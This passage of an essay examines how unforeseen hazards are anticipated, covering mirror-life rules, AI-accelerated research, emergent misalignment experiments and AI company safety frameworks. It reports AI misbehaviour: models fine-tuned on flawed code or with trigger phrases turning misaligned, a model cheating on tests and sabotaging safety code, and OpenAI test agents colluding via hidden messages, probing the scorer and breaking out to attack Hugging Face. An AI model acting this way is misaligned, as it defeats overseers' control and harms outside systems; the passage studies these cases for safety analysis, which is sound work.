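The strictest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, which prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in certain ways. A footnote lists the "creation of mirror organisms" as part of this research. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work may lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

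The American rule binds people who take federal money, but it does not make creating mirror life a crime. According to another footnote, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require legislation. Institutions that receive no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though they may lose future grants if they refuse. The policy also allows purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns.

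No globally binding ban on mirror life exists, the Straits Times reported after the Singapore meeting. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons would cover a mirror bacterium that a state developed as a weapon, but not one that a scientist made out of curiosity.

Eleven days after the date on the American policy, RAND published a broader plan, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. In it, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the first mirror organism must never be created, because containment may become impossible once it exists. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so.

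Countries would find it hard to make that promise about an ordinary weapon, since keeping it might put them at a disadvantage. Mirror bacteria would be a very poor weapon because they could infect the attacker's own population. But Kalra and colleagues warn that some governments or groups might wrongly believe they could control the bacteria, so a promise alone would not be enough. Institutes in China and the United States have issued a joint statement against creating mirror life, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*.

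### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate wants research on useful mirror molecules to continue. The dispute is about equipment and methods that could help make both medicines and mirror bacteria. The main example is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes proteins in every cell. The WHO reports that some scientists would forbid it. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016, and thinks it would greatly speed up the search for new drugs.

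Zhu also objects more generally that if scientists should halt basic research because of a danger this distant, they would need similar precautions in much of biology, chemistry, physics and computer science. This would be a strong argument against a ban on everything that might someday lead to harm, but it is weaker against the *Science* paper, which described how the harm could happen and called for giving up one organism with few expected benefits. The paper's demand for evidence of safety resembles Donahoe's demand about polywater, but scientists could meet it much more easily, by not making the organism.

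Zhu would have governments wait for a clear checkpoint, the first assembly of an ordinary living cell from its parts, before passing rules. He expects they would still have time then, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make. Kalra and colleagues think that adjusting the rules as science advances offers little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs.

Zhu's plan depends on the gap between his checkpoint and the first mirror organism being longer than governments need to act. The United States took 19 months after the *Science* article to restrict its own funding, which was quick. A treaty with inspections could easily take ten years or more. If the gap were five years, the plan would fail even if Zhu had correctly predicted the order of events.

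Others propose something between a single early ban and waiting. In the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, the organisers of an American workshop suggest "evidence gates", scientific milestones agreed in advance that would each trigger a new review. The Straits Times article similarly calls for scrutiny to increase as researchers combine more of the abilities a mirror organism would need. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Swiss foundation that studies emerging science, prefers a few clear and narrow prohibitions, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

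Narrow prohibitions are easier to enforce, but review gates are better suited to a field that is changing quickly. The two could be combined by banning the assembly of a mirror organism and requiring reviews at earlier stages. Somebody would still have to choose those stages, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

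### Why these scientists could stop

Scientists who wanted to prevent harm from mirror bacteria had several advantages over those in earlier cases:

| Case | Time before the danger | Who had to stop | What they had to give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | About six years | Physicists in rival countries | A possible weapon, with war approaching |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None, as work had begun | Biologists worldwide | Some experiments, for several months |
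| CFCs, 1974 | None, as the gases were in wide use | A worldwide industry | A profitable product |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | At least a decade | A few research groups | A distant goal with few expected benefits |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm. Szilard failed to persuade even his fellow physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions. Adamala and her colleagues needed much less cooperation, and no company or army depended on their work.

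The warning about mirror bacteria also required no great discovery. Pasteur had demonstrated molecular handedness in 1848, and immunologists already knew that immune receptors depend on it. Somebody had to connect these facts, much as somebody had to connect the bowls of water in Panama with yellow fever. By contrast, a chemist who wondered in 1928 whether CFCs were dangerous could not have looked up how chlorine destroys ozone.

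Few other fields have all these advantages. Collider physicists form a small community and take many years to build a machine, but by the time anyone reviews its safety, governments may have spent billions on it. Many laboratories can already do experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and supporters of this work expect it to help with vaccines. Researchers in such fields might recognise a danger just as clearly and still find it much harder to stop.

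Even the danger from mirror bacteria was recognised late. Zhu notes that researchers had discussed the possible risks for more than 30 years, yet the first thorough assessment appeared only after several teams had begun working towards a mirror cell. Nobody had been responsible for assessing the risks sooner. The assessment happened because a few people became worried and found immunologists and ecologists willing to check their reasoning. It came in time because mirror cells were so difficult to make. If they had been as easy to make as recombinant DNA, somebody might have made one while Church still thought they were harmless.

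People had thought of the danger of mirror life and mostly dismissed it, so it was not an unforeseen hazard. If the *Science* paper is right, scientists had underestimated the danger and corrected their mistake in time. If it is wrong, they are overestimating the danger now, as they did with recombinant DNA in 1974. Either way, the case shows that scientists can sometimes identify a possible catastrophe before making the discovery that would cause it. How often they succeed is unknown, because nobody can list the dangerous research goals that everyone still considers safe.

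## AI systems as researchers and as objects of research

Scientists had time to examine the danger of mirror bacteria because the laboratory work is slow. If AI made research much faster, they might not have that time with the next discovery. Scientists also experiment on AI systems themselves, and some of the results have surprised them.

### A century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Amodei expects much the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from growth rates:

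1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. The total amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, because developers keep improving the systems and running more of them.
3. AI systems will probably match people at almost all the mental work in research within two decades, and possibly much sooner.
4. From then on, total research effort will grow much faster than it ever has.

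More effort doesn't produce proportionately more progress, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this with a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. To make progress ten times as fast straight away, S has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as discoveries get harder, S must then grow by 40 per cent a year, which over ten years is another factor of 29. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes about 620 times as much research effort. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it catches up with people, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

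That leaves a lot of room for error, but the formula treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for laboratory work by raising the required effort roughly another tenfold. In a footnote, they also consider the economist Philip Trammell's suggestion that extra researchers might soon have nothing useful to do but wait for experiments. On one version of this suggestion, ten million times the effort raises the growth rate to about 20 per cent a year, compared with 15 per cent for ten times the normal rate. They concede that their case is then no longer clear, especially if discoveries also get harder to make. The conclusion therefore depends on how much research can proceed without waiting for experiments, and nobody can work that out from the growth of computing.

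AI researchers were divided about this even before the latest advances. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey on a similar argument, in which AI takes over nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong. The median respondent also gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

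Speed alone does not raise the total risk from discoveries, so the more important part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is that some things would not speed up. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. People would still think at their usual pace, as if technology advanced normally while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

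Institutions have fixed timetables too. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law required them to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Regulators could shorten such a notice period if they had to, but they would find it harder to shorten the time that specialists from different fields need to meet, argue and change their minds, as the scientists who assessed mirror life did.

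MacAskill and Moorhouse say their list of challenges leaves out technologies that nobody has imagined, which "might be most of them". They add that even someone who tried hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's main problems. Ord makes a similar point about scientists in 1930.

### How fast mathematics is moving

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems from a well-known list. The mathematician who keeps the list replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

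Less than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said its model found the proof in about 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it took another 17 hours. According to Scientific American, this check all but guaranteed that the proof was correct. The magazine also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, the proof was found so quickly partly because of human work that is not counted in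 the 88 hours.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more math manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from a test in which the model tried roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot.

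OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on the faulty result. The company revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

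Mathematicians also disagree about how much the results matter. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). But Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era in mathematics. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, because nobody can judge its success rate from a selection of its successes.

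Even allowing for many errors, this is strong evidence that AI has made one kind of research much faster. It is also a small example of institutions failing to keep up. If each manuscript took a specialist a week to check, checking them all would take one person about 14 years. Lean reduces that work, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Some of the papers are also very hard to read. A mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who could not follow the solution to one of his favourite problems.

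A proof about prime numbers, right or wrong, is unlikely to hurt anybody. The main exception is cryptography, because a mathematical discovery could expose messages and bank accounts that people thought were secure. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists a branch of cryptography among the subjects in which OpenAI reports new results. But people already know that codes can fail, so the danger would be a misjudged hazard.

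### Where experiments set the pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in subjects that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or take a long time. Biology involves both kinds of work. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories working at their present rate would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one year. But to develop a medicine, chemists still have to find out what a new compound does in a living body.

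Developing a drug often takes more than ten years and costs billions of dollars, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*. AI can help choose a biological target and pick promising compounds out of millions. Suppose, for illustration, that this early work takes four years and the laboratory tests and human trials take eight. If AI made the early work a hundred times as fast, the total would fall from 12 years to just over 8, so development would be only about one and a half times as fast.

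MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations, and that firms would build more laboratories and eventually automate them. All of this is plausible, but a simulation includes only the effects its designers know how to represent. A simulation of a refrigerator in 1928, for example, would have shown that CFCs worked well as a refrigerant, but not that they damage the ozone layer.

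Slow steps in research, such as clinical trials, often reveal unexpected harm. Faster design would not have made the leukaemias from gene therapy appear sooner. If AI supplies a hundred promising treatments in the time it now takes to find one, hospitals will only have the capacity to test a few of them properly. The danger will then depend on whether regulators make the others wait or accept shorter trials.

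### An accidental discovery about fine-tuning

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues came across an unforeseen hazard in AI research while studying something else. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for computer code with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice. They called this emergent misalignment, because a narrow kind of bad training had produced bad behaviour in general.

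About 20 per cent of the answers to a small set of selected questions were misaligned, meaning that they showed harmful aims or values. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is a fairer measure. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the selected questions. To find the cause, the team trained other copies on altered examples:

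| Examples used for fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
| --- | --- |
| Code with an unmentioned security flaw | About 20% on the selected questions |
| Sound code | Almost none |
| Flawed code that the user requests for a security class | Almost none |
| Flawed code only when the request contains a trigger phrase | Frequent with the phrase, almost none without it |

In the security-class version, the code is just as flawed, but the reply no longer harms the person who asked for it. Learning to write bad code was therefore not enough to cause the effect. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of deception.

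Before publishing, Betley and his colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The list included the real results, which the researchers rated as very surprising. This is better evidence of an unforeseen hazard than most histories offer, because the researchers gave their ratings before they knew which results were real. It isn't conclusive, since someone can think of a result beforehand and still find it surprising. People also already knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, but they expected a weakened model to obey harmful requests, not to offer harmful ideas in reply to innocent questions, as this one did.

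Other teams soon reproduced the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues did so by training models on bad medical advice instead of bad code, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. They also found the effect in a model small enough to run on a home computer. OpenAI researchers traced the effect partly to a pattern inside the model that is also active when the model writes as a villain, and largely reversed it by training on a few hundred good examples.

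In November 2025 Anthropic reported a version of this effect that arose without deliberately harmful examples. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tests, and the model then also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. The wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, because, as with the security class, this changed what the behaviour implied.

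Researchers could begin to predict the effect only after discovering that training on a few thousand lines of bad code could affect a model's answers on other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. From this they could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to choose which questions to test. None of the training schedules the researchers tried clearly avoided the problem while teaching the narrow task equally well.

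### The drug-discovery exercise of 2022

Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked for a small American company that used AI to search for medicines. A Swiss government institute that studies chemical and biological threats invited the company to speak at a conference about how new technology might be misused. To prepare, the team checked whether their software could propose poisons instead of medicines. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The team did not make any of the molecules.

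In their 2022 article, Urbina and his colleagues admitted that they had never considered this kind of misuse in their years of designing molecules by computer. They had associated such dangers with people who handled germs or toxic chemicals, while they themselves worked only on computers.

The result is easy to exaggerate. A computer's prediction that a molecule is toxic may be wrong, and anyone who wanted to use the molecule would still have to make it, which is difficult and often illegal. The danger was also only partly unforeseen. The company's scientists had not seen it, but the institute held its conference because others suspected that such dangers existed. The exercise is better evidence that specialists can overlook an obvious misuse of their own work, and that they can recognize it within a day once an outsider asks.

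### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were mistakenly made impossible to complete.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the American AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a system they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. About 700 then joined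 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers to their tests, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. At first they had seemed to be looking for the answers, as Fortune (2026) reported that month.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand long transcripts, so they relied on AI tools to read much of the material, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and the investigators admit they worried about discouraging other companies from allowing such inquiries. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Their account of the main events is probably sound, since it comes from the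 agents' own messages, but their count of who did what is less certain.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The danger therefore came from research on AI, before any product reached the public. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

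OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, so it had evidently considered that they might reach outside systems. It overestimated its barriers, which makes the incident a misjudged hazard. It was also partly a neglected hazard, because the behaviour that led to the attack had appeared in the company's research more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

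The scale of the cooperation is a better example of an unforeseen danger. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her, though her job is to study risks of this kind. But researchers had discussed for years whether copies of an AI system might work together against their developers' wishes. They seem to have been surprised more by how soon it happened and how well the agents organised themselves than by the idea. According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that independent investigators ask after any such incident whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. That would help to distinguish real surprises from dangers that people had warned about but nobody had followed up.

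### Can AI help people foresee harm?

Faster research would be less worrying if AI also improved people's foresight. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, and recommend building AI forecasters and advisers early, partly because better decisions would help with problems that nobody has identified yet. They also point out that a single AI system could be an expert in many sciences at once. This would help because specialists have often had the facts they needed without connecting them, as with mirror bacteria.

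There is little evidence yet of how well this would work. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, expert forecasters still did better than the best language models on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about future events. Even a model that outperformed them would only have shown that it could judge possibilities someone had already put into a question, whereas to anticipate an unforeseen hazard it would have to identify the possibility itself.

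A better test would be whether a model can predict dangers that were discovered after its training data ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training a model on material in chronological order, so that it could practise predicting 2016 after training on material up to 2015. Researchers could also train a model only on what had been published by 1973 and ask it what harm CFCs might do. An ordinary modern model would be useless for this test because its training data already describes how CFCs damage the ozone layer.

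The researchers would also have to ask about hundreds of harmless substances, because a model that flags every substance would pass the CFC question. Suppose one new substance in 10,000 is seriously dangerous, and a model flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the safe ones. Among 10,000 substances, it would raise about 100 false alarms and would probably catch the dangerous one. Fewer than one warning in 100 would be right, which might lead people to ignore them all. The warnings could still be useful, because chemists could study 100 substances much more thoroughly than 10,000.

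People would need to know a model's error rate before they could rely on its warnings. The mathematician in Information Age asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's new results, and ChatGPT called it a serious hallucination. Without a record of how often ChatGPT is right about such results, it is hard to tell whether this was a valuable warning or a mistake.

Predicting dangers can also help people who want to do harm. Software that predicts which compounds are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but Urbina's team showed that it can also help someone find them. If an AI system were very good at identifying overlooked dangers, its owners would have to keep its findings secret, and they might not manage to for long.

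### What experiments add to the histories

To study the cause of emergent misalignment, Betley and his colleagues could change one feature of their training examples, train another copy of the model and compare the two. Physicists still disagree about why the Castle Bravo bomb was so powerful, and nobody can test an explanation by exploding it again without the lithium-7. As a result, researchers understood more about the cause of emergent misalignment within a few months than physicists do about Bravo after seventy years.

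Researchers can also easily repeat a test on an AI model. If the model gives misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time, there is a 54 per cent chance that none of ten answers will be misaligned (0.94^10 ≈ 0.54). With 100 answers, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. The doctors who tested gene therapy faced a similar problem with their first few patients, but could not treat a hundred more children just to measure the risk.

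The fine-tuning experiments hurt nobody, and anyone who doubts the results can repeat them on a small model. But the experiments can't be used to estimate how often dangerous surprises occur, because researchers are far more likely to publish a strange result than the many runs in which nothing odd happens.

Repeating tests also fails to reveal a harm if the tests leave out the conditions that cause it. Betley's altered model would have passed almost any number of questions that lacked the trigger phrase. Small experiments similarly miss dangers that come from scale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on information from hundreds of others running at the same time, so OpenAI could have tested a single agent for months without seeing a similar attack.

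## Lists of known dangers compared with provision for unknown ones

Before OpenAI releases a powerful model, it tests the model for a list of specific dangers, such as whether it can help a beginner make a known biological weapon. Other AI developers do much the same, and lawmakers have begun to write similar lists into law. For dangers not on a list, people have to rely on general precautions, such as starting small or sealing off an experiment. Doctors, biologists and engineers have tried most of these precautions, with mixed results.

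### How a list works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI names a capability and describes how it could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It sets thresholds. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.
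3. It tests the model, first with automated tests and then, if necessary, with slower checks such as laboratory studies.
4. It attaches safeguards. A model at the High level needs them before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too.

In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a system that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written down nearly the same warning sign in 2023, so the list covered this danger. But the company had also expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, and the revision was still only a plan in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026.

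The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for four things: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. The last threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason.

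Anthropic separates its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, a critic, points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy's contents at any time, and calls the February 2026 version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

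Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works along the same lines. The company calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests meant to show when a model is nearing one. Since September 2025 the levels have covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and the company has also set out how it would handle models that might undermine human control.

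The great advantage of naming a danger is that people can check whether anyone has dealt with it. Anthropic could admit in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late only because its rule said what to test and when (Anthropic, 2026). The company also set a goal that nobody could set for an unforeseen hazard, which was to find ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company compared the two and reached the goal in October 2026.

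Even so, named dangers are getting harder to test for. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automated research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore began publishing separate reports on how its strongest models might sabotage its work.

### What the laws list

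California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

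New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's definition.

An AI system that invented the next CFC would fall outside this definition for three separate reasons. Nobody could have foreseen the harm, it would build up over decades instead of in a single incident, and it would take none of the three forms. There is still a decent argument for a law this narrow. A state can fairly fine a company for skipping a test it had promised to run, but if it fined the company for failing to foresee a danger, a court would have to decide which dangers the company should have foreseen.

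Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks, but it also requires developers to search in a structured way for other large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society. Some of their tests must be open-ended, to reveal unexpected behaviour. This is the clearest provision for unlisted dangers in any of these rules. It is also the hardest to enforce, because when a company reports no new risks, it can be difficult to tell whether it searched badly or there were none to find.

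| Rules | Named dangers | Provision for anything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Periodic review, and research on five further areas |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Thresholds change as the company learns more |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | The company adds levels over time |
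| EU code, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Developers must look for other risks |
| California and New York | Weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by AI, loss of control | None in the definition |

### OpenAI's search for unknown unknowns

OpenAI once promised more on unknown dangers than it does now. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called the company's list of dangers "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the five main elements of its policy. The company promised to continually run a process to identify new categories of catastrophic risk. Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible, repeated the promise in a statement for US senators. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAl*, he named paranoia as a guiding principle, since people who carefully check the obvious things can still miss something important.

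The best-documented result of this work is a contest in which OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas about less obvious dangers from its models. It received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. The winning ideas included ways to start a financial crisis, find targets for blackmail and interfere with patients' medicine. About 70 per cent of the entrants stressed persuasion (online radicalisation, for example), which was already on OpenAI's list.

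This suggests that people asked to name overlooked dangers mostly name familiar ones. But the contest was a poor test of this, because OpenAI asked about catastrophic misuse. Entrants had no reason to look for unintended harm, which accounts for most of the unforeseen hazards in the history of science.

OpenAI dropped the promise when it rewrote the framework in April 2025, and did not mention the removal among the twelve key changes it listed. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means that somebody can identify how the harm would come about, so an unforeseen hazard does not qualify. The safeguards have the same limit, since developers must show that they have dealt with "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm.

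At the same time, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. OpenAI has since included this danger as one of four categories in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian law and the EU code.

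OpenAI may well still look for unknown dangers without promising to. It keeps a second list of capabilities that it can't yet measure properly or whose dangers it doesn't understand well enough, such as deliberately doing badly on safety tests. But that list also includes only capabilities that someone has already identified, and outsiders can no longer hold the company to looking for others.

One item on the main lists indirectly covers unforeseen hazards. OpenAI tracks AI that speeds up AI research because new risks might then appear faster than people could identify them, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for its threshold on automated research. A limit based on the speed of research can be set without predicting what the research will find, so this is probably the most useful item on either list for unforeseen hazards. Both companies currently apply it only to research on AI itself,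 although Anthropic mentions energy, robotics and weapons as other fields where very fast progress could be dangerous.

Companies can also argue about unknown forms of a known danger. Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and direct tests. It also claims to have considered enough threats, but warns that a model's abilities might change suddenly as models grow. These arguments are sensible, but emergent misalignment surprised specialists in this subject less than two years earlier.

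### Experiments of concern in biology

Biologists have worked with lists of known dangers for longer. In 2004, three years after the mousepox paper, a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven "experiments of concern" that it said should receive special review. These were experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resistant to treatment, make it more harmful, make it more contagious, let it infect new species, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. Because the list covered only microbes, the committee expected it to grow.

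Two years later another committee, led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, warned against relying on lists of particular germs, because new techniques might produce threats that involved no listed germ, or no germ at all. The committee wanted officials to consider a broader range of threats and to ask which properties make an agent dangerous.

American policy at first relied on lists of known dangers. From 2012, the government required special review only for experiments that involved both one of 15 listed agents and one of seven listed effects. Mousepox was not a listed agent, so the policy would not have covered American scientists who repeated the mousepox experiment that helped to inspire the Fink list.

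In May 2024 the government announced a policy that covered many more agents and had a separate category for germs that might cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives germs new or stronger abilities, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The present policy, which bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, is dated July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order.

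The Fink list was better than the 2012 policy in one important way, because it described results rather than particular germs. An entry such as "makes a germ more contagious" applies to every germ and to methods nobody has invented yet. A list of results can therefore catch some hazards whose mechanism is unforeseen, if the harm is of a familiar kind. A list written in 1928 would not have caught CFCs, because nobody would have thought to include "thins the ozone layer".

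### The two concerns side by side

| | Known dangerous capabilities | Unforeseen hazards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people fear | A named ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon | An effect that nobody has described |
| Who causes the harm | Criminals, hostile states, or AI systems acting against their developers' wishes | Mostly researchers, companies and customers who mean no harm |
| Evidence available beforehand | Tests of the ability | Past surprises, new conditions, odd results |
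| Safeguard | Measures aimed at the threat, such as refusals, identity checks and security | Small first steps, containment, reporting, reserves |
| How the approach fails | The danger isn't on the list, or the test misses it | Nobody knows when to act or when to stop, or the harm is too fast |

An identity check may stop a terrorist, but it does not stop a chemist from selling, in good faith, a useful product that later proves harmful. So a company could follow its list of known dangers perfectly and be no safer from unknown ones.

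In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice with fixed odds. His argument is convincing for his examples, cyberattacks and biological weapons. People can also influence the risk from unforeseen hazards by going more slowly or exposing fewer people, but they can't design safeguards specifically for hazards they haven't identified.

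A list of known dangers is harder to ignore than a vague duty to be careful. A regulator can find out whether a company ran a required test, and staff can complain if it didn't. General precautions set no obvious standard to meet, so a company could claim to be taking them while doing almost nothing. But a precise rule about the wrong danger is useless. The practical question is how much each general precaution costs and whether it works.

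### Starting small

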